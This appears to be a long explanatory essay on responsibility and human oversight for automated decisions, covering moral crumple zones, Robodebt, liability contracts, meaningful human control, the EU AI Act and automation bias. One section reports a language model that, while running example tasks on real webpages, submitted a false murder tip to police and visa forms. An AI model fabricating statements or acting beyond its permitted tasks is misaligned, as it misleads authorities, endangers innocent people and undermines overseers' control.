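This argument is humane and probably right about some of the guilt. But a hospital still had to decide how the machine would rank patients, and the family of the one who died may want to know why, for example, the machine ranked younger people higher. Relieving the doctor is defensible if the hospital answers for the ranking. It would be much worse if the hospital also said that the decision was the machine's. People who would otherwise have to answer for a decision may be the most eager to find a responsibility gap.

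### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who deserves little of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, and so protect the technology and the company behind it, despite having had only limited control.

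In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. American accident investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the company supervised its test drivers badly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

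Vasquez was partly to blame, so the case is not a pure example of a crumple zone, but it fits Elish's description in how the blame was divided. Uber designed a job in which one person had to watch a car drive itself for hours and then react within seconds, and only that person was convicted of a crime.

Sometimes people formally make a decision but have little chance to override the computer. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes how American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. The crews had ten seconds to veto what the computer proposed, their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they had too little training on a complicated system.

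Cummings was more worried about the opposite problem, that operators may feel too little responsibility. She argued that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from what they do. She cited Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 70% of people refused to give the shocks when they could see the victim, but only 35% refused when the victim was out of contact. This evidence is indirect because the experiments tested distance from the victim, not the effect of a computer interface. Both problems can occur together. An official who confirms hundreds of rejected claims a day may feel that the software is deciding, while the claimants see her signature and blame her.

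Some evidence suggests that people make better decisions when they have to answer for them. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which some participants had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights. Those participants missed fewer problems, wrongly followed the automation less often and did better overall. But an official can respond to this pressure only if she has the time and information to check the system's output.

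### An experiment on feeling responsible

In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. After each one, they had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. The unsafe actions were greyed out, and participants believed an AI had done this. One group could choose from all six actions, and the others from four, two or one.

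In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People who could choose only one action felt less responsible than people in the other three groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. The one-option group made the best decisions in the first nine rounds because the only action they could choose was the right one. People with two or four options did not make detectably better decisions than people with six.

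Faas and colleagues see a dilemma, because the restriction that made people more accurate also made them feel less responsible. People with two buttons felt more responsible for the final crash than people with one, although nobody in any group could have prevented it. More troubling, an organisation could therefore make its reviewers feel responsible by giving them a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

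Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed between the one-option and six-option groups, although the abstract describes them as unchanged. Faas and colleagues infer that participants were treating the AI as a moral agent. That seems too quick, because participants rated the statement that the system "was responsible for the crash", and someone can agree with that in the causal sense, as they might about a faulty brake. The participants were also inexperienced people watching videos, with nothing real at stake, so a benefits officer who meets the claimant might feel differently.

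### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that accountability for automated decisions can fail even when the system uses no machine learning. The government used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover what it thought were overpaid benefits. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's income records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread that income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, lost her job, and received benefits from January to June. She truthfully reported no income for those 13 fortnights. The tax office's records show A$26,000 for the year, which the scheme averages to A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight,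 she appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. The scheme calculates a debt of A$5,850, though she owes nothing.

Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually looked for better evidence, for instance by asking employers. Under the automated scheme, people had to find payslips or bank statements themselves, sometimes from several years earlier. If they did not reply or couldn't find the documents, the department could use the average. The system therefore decided unless a person objected, and objecting required records that many people no longer had.

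Several people could have stopped it. According to Catherine Holmes's royal commission, lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging like this was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet left that problem out. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in individual cases that an average didn't prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so it did not have to defend the method in open court in those cases. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn about the rulings.

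In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded in a Federal Court case that one such debt was invalid. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The royal commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

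None of this fits Matthias's argument, because the officials controlled the rule and could foresee what it would do to anyone with irregular earnings. The people who knew about the problem did not have to answer for it. That fell to people such as the telephone staff, who could not change the rule. One department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the policy and legislation, so each could rely on the other.

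Officials eventually answered for some of it. Holmes reported in 2023, and in 2024 Australia's public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. The commissioner could not penalise those who had already left. The government had repaid the money and settled the class action, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The first large refunds came in 2020, about five years after the scheme began.

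A trained model would have made this worse in one respect, because the department could have claimed that nobody understood how it estimated the debts. Anyone who divides A$26,000 by 26 can see the mistake in the actual scheme, which made it hard to defend once it reached a court.

### A false tip to the police

In a more recent case, a system did something its developers didn't expect. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the place and time of a killing. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), whose account comes from ABC News, Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen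 webpages.

The tip went to spam and never reached homicide detectives. If it had, they might have wasted time on it or begun to suspect an innocent person who fitted the description.

Anthropic found the incident on September 28, 72 days after it happened, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. It published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on October 9. The company described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and it notified the agencies involved and the White House. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

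It was easy to establish who should answer, because Anthropic had both built the model and put it to work. The responsibility gap was also smaller than it might seem. Anthropic's staff probably didn't foresee a false murder tip, but they had thought about what could go wrong on real websites. According to 102.5 The Bone, they had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anyone who lets a model act on random webpages can foresee that some will have forms on which a false entry does harm.

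The delay is the more serious failure. The police did not know that a machine had written the tip, so they could not have asked anybody to explain it, whereas a claimant who receives a refusal at least knows that someone has refused her. The police depended entirely on Anthropic to find the incident and admit it.

Besides the tip, an Anthropic model had also submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, 19 of them in August, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department processed none of them. A White House task force then told all AI companies that they must report such incidents and correct them. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's statement demands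 explanations from companies but specifies no penalties, so it is unclear what happens to a company that gives none.

### Who pays, the developer or the deployer

Most automated decisions involve at least two organisations, which often agree by contract which of them will bear a loss. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI in England. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the group thinks that negligence will probably be the main framework where no contract settles who is liable, and that judges can adapt existing law case by case. Proving what caused the harm will be a central difficulty, so good records are important.

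Leaving liability to contracts is reasonable when two well-informed companies bargain on equal terms. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded in September that they often don't. It found that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power, fewer resources and little ability to spot risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

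A hypothetical example shows why the committee's principle makes sense. A developer sells the same software to 30 councils, and each contract limits the developer's liability to £10,000. The software has a fault that will cost each council £200,000, and a £500,000 test would reveal it. The test is worth its cost because the councils would lose £6 million in total. But the developer risks only £300,000, so it saves money by skipping the test, and no single council would spend £500,000 to avoid losing £200,000. If the developer had to pay for the whole loss, it would run the test.

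Developers can fairly object that they don't control how customers use a general-purpose model. A company that sells a language model for drafting letters should not have to pay when a council uses it to decide who is homeless. The committee's principle would sometimes place liability on the deployer, which knows its claimants and can see when complaints start to rise. It would be sensible to make developers liable for faults the product had when they sold it, and deployers liable for using it unsuitably or ignoring signs of trouble. Shifting liability to developers would have made no difference to Robodebt, because the government designed the scheme itself.

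A person affected by an automated decision is not a party to the contract between the software vendor and the organization using the software, so she needs a separate legal claim. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination instead of suing each employer that had used its software to screen his job applications. In 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The European Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product and do not require a victim to prove that the developer was careless. They apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, and cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who has only lost her housing benefit can't use them.

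A claimant who is refused will usually do best to appeal against the agency, whoever wrote the software. The agency can recover money from the developer later if the contract allows it. But to answer the appeal, the agency needs to know which facts and rules produced the refusal, and the developer may treat these as a trade secret. An agency should therefore secure access to this information before it buys the software, because it will have little bargaining power once the first claimant asks for an explanation.

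## What human control of a decision consists in

An agency cannot fairly blame an official for a decision she could not prevent. Many policies try to give officials control by requiring a "human in the loop", but that phrase only describes a person's place in a process.

Suppose a welfare agency uses a trained model to look for fraud. The model flags a claimant called Daniel because he has received €4,000 and registered at his sister's address. A caseworker sees a risk score of 87 out of 100 and a button marked "Confirm". If she presses it, the agency suspends his benefit while it investigates. Daniel's file contains a letter explaining that he sold his car and is staying with his sister until he finds a flat. Neither fact affects his benefit.

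### In, on and out of the loop

When a human is in the loop, the system's output takes effect only after the human acts. When a human is on the loop, the system runs by itself, but the human supervises it and can step in. Humans are out of the loop if nobody can step in while the system operates.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that people use "in the loop" loosely. It can mean a person who labels training examples or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose distinguishing "in the loop" from "on the loop" by what causes the decision. A person in the loop is constitutive, because the process produces no decision without her. A person on the loop is corrective, because the system produces a decision by default but she can prevent, change or override it. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role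 to a switch. A person whose signature is compulsory is in the loop, however routine signing has become.

The agency could turn the caseworker's gate into a switch by suspending every flagged claim after 24 hours unless she objected. Her screen might look almost the same, but the result would be different whenever she did nothing. If she is off sick, Daniel keeps receiving his benefit under the gate, because suspending it requires her approval. Under the switch, his benefit is suspended after 24 hours. Requiring her approval isn't always safer for the person affected, though. If she also has to approve every new award, applicants get no money while she is away.

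Corrective involvement can also come at different times. A supervisor might watch the flags arrive and stop one before the suspension takes effect. A manager might review last month's flags and raise the threshold. A policy team might decide beforehand that a shared address is never grounds for a flag, and revisit the rule as results come in. Baum and Laux call these synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory involvement, respectively. Only the supervisor can keep Daniel's payment from being suspended this week, but the manager and the policy team may protect thousands of later claimants.

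Baum and Laux think anticipatory control may still work for AI agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to check each action. That seems right, but such control depends on people foreseeing what could go wrong. Anthropic's rules for the model that sent the false murder tip, for instance, did not cover forms.

### In the loop without control

A caseworker who confirms every flag unread is causally necessary to each suspension but has no influence on who gets suspended. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may oversee a system better than someone who approves everything in it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility for preventing harm but no means of doing so. (European data protection law has its own test of whether a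 person's involvement is real.)

A caseworker who does think about each case may still be a poor check on the model. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case with a hospital doctor who has used an early-warning system for so long that she sees danger in the patterns it picks out. The doctor uses what she learned from the system even when she overrides it. Similarly, a caseworker who has handled the model's flags for ten years may have learned to find shared addresses suspicious. She could read Daniel's file carefully and agree with the model partly because she learned from its flags what fraud looks like. Such learning can improve a person's judgement, but it makes her agreement weaker evidence that the model is right.

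### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Diplomats and campaigners faced the same problem with weapons. After Heyns's 2013 report, states discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva, and the British campaign group Article 36 demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for one of those meetings, Roff and Moyes (2016) trace the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells her to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the attack in any substantial sense.

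The second premise explains the word "meaningful", which Roff and Moyes treat mainly as a sign that negotiators still have to define the concept. They propose that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and users who have accurate information about the technology, its purpose and the setting. It also requires that someone can intervene in time and that people are accountable for what they do or fail to do. They want these safeguards to begin when a weapon is designed and continue after its use, because a soldier in the field can't make up for a badly designed weapon.

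The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who wrote about deceptive robots with Amanda Sharkey, offered a more definite scale. Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted it from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person has to approve it.
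4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement.

Sharkey thought only the first level was ideal. He would accept the second if the person had the time and attention to deliberate, and he rejected the other three, which include both a gate (level 3) and a switch (level 4). His reason was that people under pressure rely on fast, automatic thinking, which leads them to suppress doubt, favour whatever a computer suggests and ignore missing evidence. They also invent stories to connect the few facts available, so they can mistake people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. A hurried caseworker could similarly mistake €4,000 from a car sale for undeclared wages.

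Sharkey's objection to approval seems too general. A commander who receives one suggested target, all the evidence and an hour to think may deliberate better than one who must choose quickly from a list of ten. If deliberation makes choosing from a list acceptable, it should be able to make approval acceptable too. His warning still applies to the caseworker, whose screen shows a score and a button and gives her no reason to look for Daniel's letter.

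### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control that apply well beyond weapons. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to accept that others can hold her responsible for those effects.

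Whether a decision tracks a reason depends on what the decision would have been if the facts had been different. The agency has a good reason to suspend Daniel's benefit if he is hiding wages, but not if he sold a car and reported the sale. If the model and the caseworker together would suspend it in both cases, their decision does not track the reason for having fraud checks, even if he is in fact hiding wages.

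The condition applies to the people and the software together. If the caseworker reads the letter and clears the flag, she responds to facts that the model does not. But software can also satisfy the condition when no person reviews the decision. Kela's housing-allowance robot, for example, responds to a new pension, which is the fact the law makes relevant. People can therefore control some decisions through the rules they write, without approving each one. This works much less well for fraud, because nobody can list in advance every innocent reason for a deposit.

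Tracing fails in Daniel's case if the agency has divided the work badly. The caseworker knows that Daniel will blame her, but she doesn't know why his score is 87. The engineer who built the model understands the score, but she thinks of herself as supplying a tool and never hears about suspensions. The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility. The head of the fraud unit could meet this condition by learning how the model works and how often its flags are wrong, and by accepting responsibility for the decision to use it.

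More capable machines could make tracking easier. A language model could read Daniel's letter and withdraw the flag, which would make the system more responsive to reasons than a caseworker with no time to open the file. But more capable machines don't make anyone accept responsibility, and they may leave fewer people who understand the system well enough to accept it.

### Whose reasons should count

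A system can respond to one person's reasons and not to another's, so whether it meets the tracking condition depends heavily on which reasons count as relevant. Robodebt responded quite well to its sponsors' wish to recover money cheaply from large numbers of people. If that was the relevant reason, the scheme met the condition, although it was unlawful.

The people in Daniel's case have different reasons. The caseworker wants to finish her queue, her manager wants to show savings, and Daniel wants his money, which he would want even if he were cheating. For a public benefit, the best starting point is probably the reasons the law recognises, such as whether he has undeclared income. Legislators chose them in public, and Daniel can cite them in an appeal. The caseworker's judgement should count where the law leaves her discretion. Daniel should not have a veto, but the system needs some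 way to take in his explanation, or it cannot respond to facts that only he knows.

Like accuracy, control in this sense doesn't make a cruel law just. It also helps less with private employers, because the law forbids them some reasons for rejecting an applicant and lets them decide on most of the others. Hiring software could track the employer's reasons perfectly and ignore everything the applicant cares about.

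### Whether anyone can verify control

Critics object that these conditions are too vague to check. An inspector can't see whether a caseworker would have cleared a different flag, and two inspectors may disagree about which reasons are relevant.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, makes a similar objection to the EU's AI Act. The Act requires that reviewers be able to override a system, but regulators can observe only procedures, such as whether an organisation has appointed and trained someone. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the point is good. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. Daniel's caseworker would appear on such a chart even if she never opened a file.

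The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was partly deliberate. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the term with a "constructive ambiguity" that may help states with different positions reach agreement. That ambiguity does not help inspectors, however. In a separate paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose making the idea precise through "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers a weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will carry out its tasks. The "then" part states which level of control the law requires, using a slightly modified version of Noel Sharkey's scale. A welfare agency could write similar rules. For example, if a flag would stop someone's only income, a caseworker must first read the file and hear from the claimant.

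An inspector could also test tracking directly by copying 50 flagged files, adding an innocent explanation to each copy, and sending the copies through the model and the caseworkers. If nearly all of them still led to suspension, the process would not be responding to explanations. To test tracing, she could pick a flag and ask the agency who can explain it and who answers for it. These tests don't settle how much responsiveness is enough, and caseworkers may be more careful if they suspect a test. But the tests show that tracking and tracing are no harder to check than many other legal standards, such as reasonable care.

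### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, time, skill, authority and freedom from penalty for overriding the system. The AI Act covers some of these needs in two articles on high-risk systems. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14 sets out what developers' systems must make possible, and Article 26 sets out whom deployers must put in charge of oversight.

| Need | For Daniel's caseworker | Articles 14 and 26 |
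|---|---|---|
| Information | The facts behind the score, and his letter | She must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. Neither article mentions the claimant's side. |
| Time | Long enough to read the file | Neither article mentions it, though "necessary support" might include it. |
| Skill | Knowledge of benefit law and of the model's usual mistakes | Deployers must choose people with competence and training. |
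| Authority | Power to clear the flag without asking a manager | She must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and deployers must give reviewers authority. |
| Freedom from penalty | No mark against her for a well-founded override | Neither article mentions it. |

The caseworker also needs enough time to read each file, which is easy to overlook because time costs money. If she receives 90 flags in a working day of seven and a half hours, she has five minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she can read about 22 and has to decide the other 68 more or less on the score alone. The agency would need four caseworkers to read them all. If it hires only one, it is in effect letting the model decide most cases, even if its policy requires human control.

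An agency can also penalise overrides without meaning to. If confirming a flag takes one click, clearing it requires a written justification, and managers rank staff by the number of cases they close, a caseworker who clears flags will look slow. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that systems penalise the very person whom the Act expects to override them. This is an opinion column, not a study, but the risk is plausible. The agency should still require justifications, since a caseworker might clear a flag on a friend, but it could ask for a short reason whether she confirms or clears a flag, and judge her by the quality of her reasons instead of the number of cases she closes.

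Article 14 also requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers (its term for developers) and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a caseworker who knows about automation bias may still rely too heavily on the system's output if they have only five minutes per file. How well reviewers catch errors is a separate question that experiments can help answer.

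The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. Deployers of any high-risk system must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, and must suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They generally have to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, so Daniel would at least know that a model was involved.

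Even an ideal caseworker would miss some problems because she sees one file at a time. She might clear Daniel's flag without realising that the model flags nearly everyone who moves in with a relative. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend layers of oversight, in which some people check individual outputs, others look for patterns across many cases, and others enforce the rules.

### When the European duties begin

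For most decisions about people, these duties under the Act start in December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and came into force on July 27, six days before they would have begun. Guides to the Act differ on the date. McClune's column, from November 2026, gives December 2027, while the IAPP's article warned small firms about gaps to fill before the original start date of August 2, 2026.

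Articles 14 and 26 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for sorting job applications and certain systems that control access to essential public services as examples of high-risk uses. A model that leads an agency to suspend benefits would probably count as high-risk too. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only applies rules written entirely by people, so these duties might not apply to a scheme like Robodebt.

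The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the starting date only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If Daniel's agency introduces its model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it will have almost three years before it must give his caseworker the training, authority and support that Article 26 requires.

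## How well people catch a machine's errors

A reviewer can have the training, authority and time to correct a system and still miss its mistakes. Daniel's caseworker might read his whole file and still suspend his benefit because a score of 87 makes an ordinary car sale look suspicious. Researchers have tested reviewers in medicine, hiring and criminal justice, and the results cast doubt on human review as a safeguard, though many laws rely on it.

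### Why errors get past reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The caseworker shows it if she suspends Daniel because the model flagged him, even though his letter explains the money. She also shows it if she overlooks an obvious fraud because the model did not flag it.

People can become much less accurate when a machine gives them a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only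 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows that expertise gives only partial protection, but its figures don't predict error rates in practice, because no hospital would knowingly keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

Reviewers also become complacent when errors are rare. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Later research found that people check a machine that is usually right less closely than one that often fails, especially if they have other work to do. Reviewers may therefore check a fraud model that is right 19 times out of 20 less closely than a much worse one.

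Bainbridge also warned that skills fade without practice. A caseworker who has spent five years confirming flags may no longer be good at investigating a claim from scratch, and a colleague who joined after the agency adopted the model may never have learned how. Agencies often buy software because it is more accurate than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

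People defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Experts under time pressure didn't abandon right answers more often, but when they did, their estimates were further off.

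Finally, disagreeing with the system can be risky for the caseworker. If she clears a flag and the claimant turns out to be cheating, the file shows that she ignored a warning. If she wrongly confirms a flag, she has followed the system's recommendation, and the claimant is the first to suffer. She therefore has a reason to agree even when she has noticed the mistake, although she may still be blamed if the case becomes a scandal.

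### When review adds mistakes

Suppose software produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 40% of the wrong ones, which leaves 30. She also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 right ones, which adds about 28 new errors and brings the total to about 58. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so even a 3% rate of wrongly overturning them adds more errors than she removes.

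To find the point at which review breaks even, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs she overturns. Her corrections remove *ce* and her own mistakes add *f*(1 − *e*), so review reduces the total only if

c > f(1 − e) / e

Here she has to catch 0.03 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 57%, of the software's mistakes just to keep the total number of mistakes from rising.

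The result depends heavily on how good the software is. If it were wrong 20% of the time, she would need to catch only 12% of its mistakes. If it were wrong 1% of the time, she would need to catch 297%, which is impossible. The same reviewer can be a great help with bad software and do harm with good software. (In practice her habits would change too. If she trusted the software more, she would probably spoil fewer right outputs but also catch fewer wrong ones.)

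In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) came close to measuring these rates. They asked 12 people with teaching experience to score teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and comments. They had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale. The participants caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and doubted 10% of the correct scores. Overturning every score they doubted would have reduced mistakes only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. Although the participants missed more than half of the planted errors, the AI's unaltered feedback brought their own scores closer to the reference scores, reducing the average error from 0.87 points to 0.73.

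The break-even calculation may undervalue review because it counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who prevented 20 wrongful refusals but caused 28 small overpayments would appear to do more harm than good. The calculation also leaves out how reviewers catch errors. A caseworker who telephones Daniel may learn something the model could not have known, which gives her a much better chance of catching an error than someone who sees only the model's data. Most experiments don't let reviewers contact the person affected, so they may underestimate how useful review can be when that person takes part.

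### The control problem

The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues use the term "the control problem" for people's tendency to become complacent or too deferential when they supervise a reliable but imperfect machine. They think training cannot remove this tendency. They conclude that, with some exceptions, organisations should use decision tools where the stakes are high only if the tools are significantly better than people at the task. Complacent reviewers will miss the mistakes of a tool that is only about as good as an expert, but their complacency matters much less when the tool is nearly perfect, because it makes few mistakes.

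One of their exceptions is for tools that are plainly flawed. People stay alert when they use such a tool, and it may still help if it draws on information they lack, such as patterns in thousands of past cases. The danger is greatest with tools of middling quality, and a tool that improves a little every year can become dangerous without anyone noticing.

Zerilli and his colleagues prefer to divide the decision between software and people. At a border, software could check passports while officers decide whom to question. Nobody would have to watch the software do something it does better than people, and the officers would have enough work of their own to stay alert and in practice.

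This is good advice about where to use people's attention, but a tool that is better than people on average can still fail one group, such as claimants with irregular wages. A complacent reviewer would probably not notice. Someone also has to show that the tool is better. One risk assessment system in Washington, D.C. was in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, attributed this to a long-held assumption that someone had rigorously validated the system.

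If Zerilli and his colleagues are right, people catch a smaller share of machines' mistakes as machines improve and make fewer of them. That would weaken one common reason for keeping a person in the process.

### Rules that assume people can do it

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 relied on officials' discretion to depart from the machine's output, and seven called for human involvement that was in some way "meaningful". He argued that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which people mostly cannot do.

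An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and Green found that they tend to override algorithms at the wrong times. He also doubted the usual ways of making human involvement meaningful, because explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. Police in London, for example, could reject the matches suggested by a facial recognition system, but they judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

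Green's second argument is that these rules make faulty systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, if they were warned about its weaknesses and used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replied that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the defendant depends on the judge's ability to spot a bad score. The court had little evidence that judges can do this. Austria's employment service likewise praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then reassured critics that it was just a "second opinion" for staff to review.

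This second argument seems stronger than the first. It holds even if review is of some use, as long as officials rely on it without checking that it works. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also wrote before people could ask a language model to find the passage in a file that supports its answer, which makes some outputs much easier to check.

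### Judges who ignore the score

Much of Green's evidence concerned risk scores in criminal justice. He and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran experiments in which people recruited online predicted how defendants would behave, with or without an algorithm's advice. The advice made predictions more accurate, but people were usually wrong when they departed from it, judged its accuracy badly, and showed racial bias in how they used it. In a later experiment, seeing a risk score led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

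These participants weren't judges, but field studies in several American jurisdictions found that real judges often ignored the scores too, usually by detaining defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Some studies also found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. As with the New York bail decisions, it is hard to tell how many of the overrides were mistakes, but the racial difference is much harder to excuse.

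In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experiments on how people interact with machines. They found that people sometimes follow a machine too readily, as the radiologists did, and sometimes resist it, as the judges did. People seem willing to rely on an algorithm's support, sometimes too much, but dislike giving up their authority to decide. That doesn't fully explain why the two groups differed, since the radiologists also had the final say. An agency therefore can't assume that its staff will err in one direction.

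### A test with a discriminatory system

European law requires human oversight partly to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then used the results to train models to predict how well an applicant would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" models did not use either.

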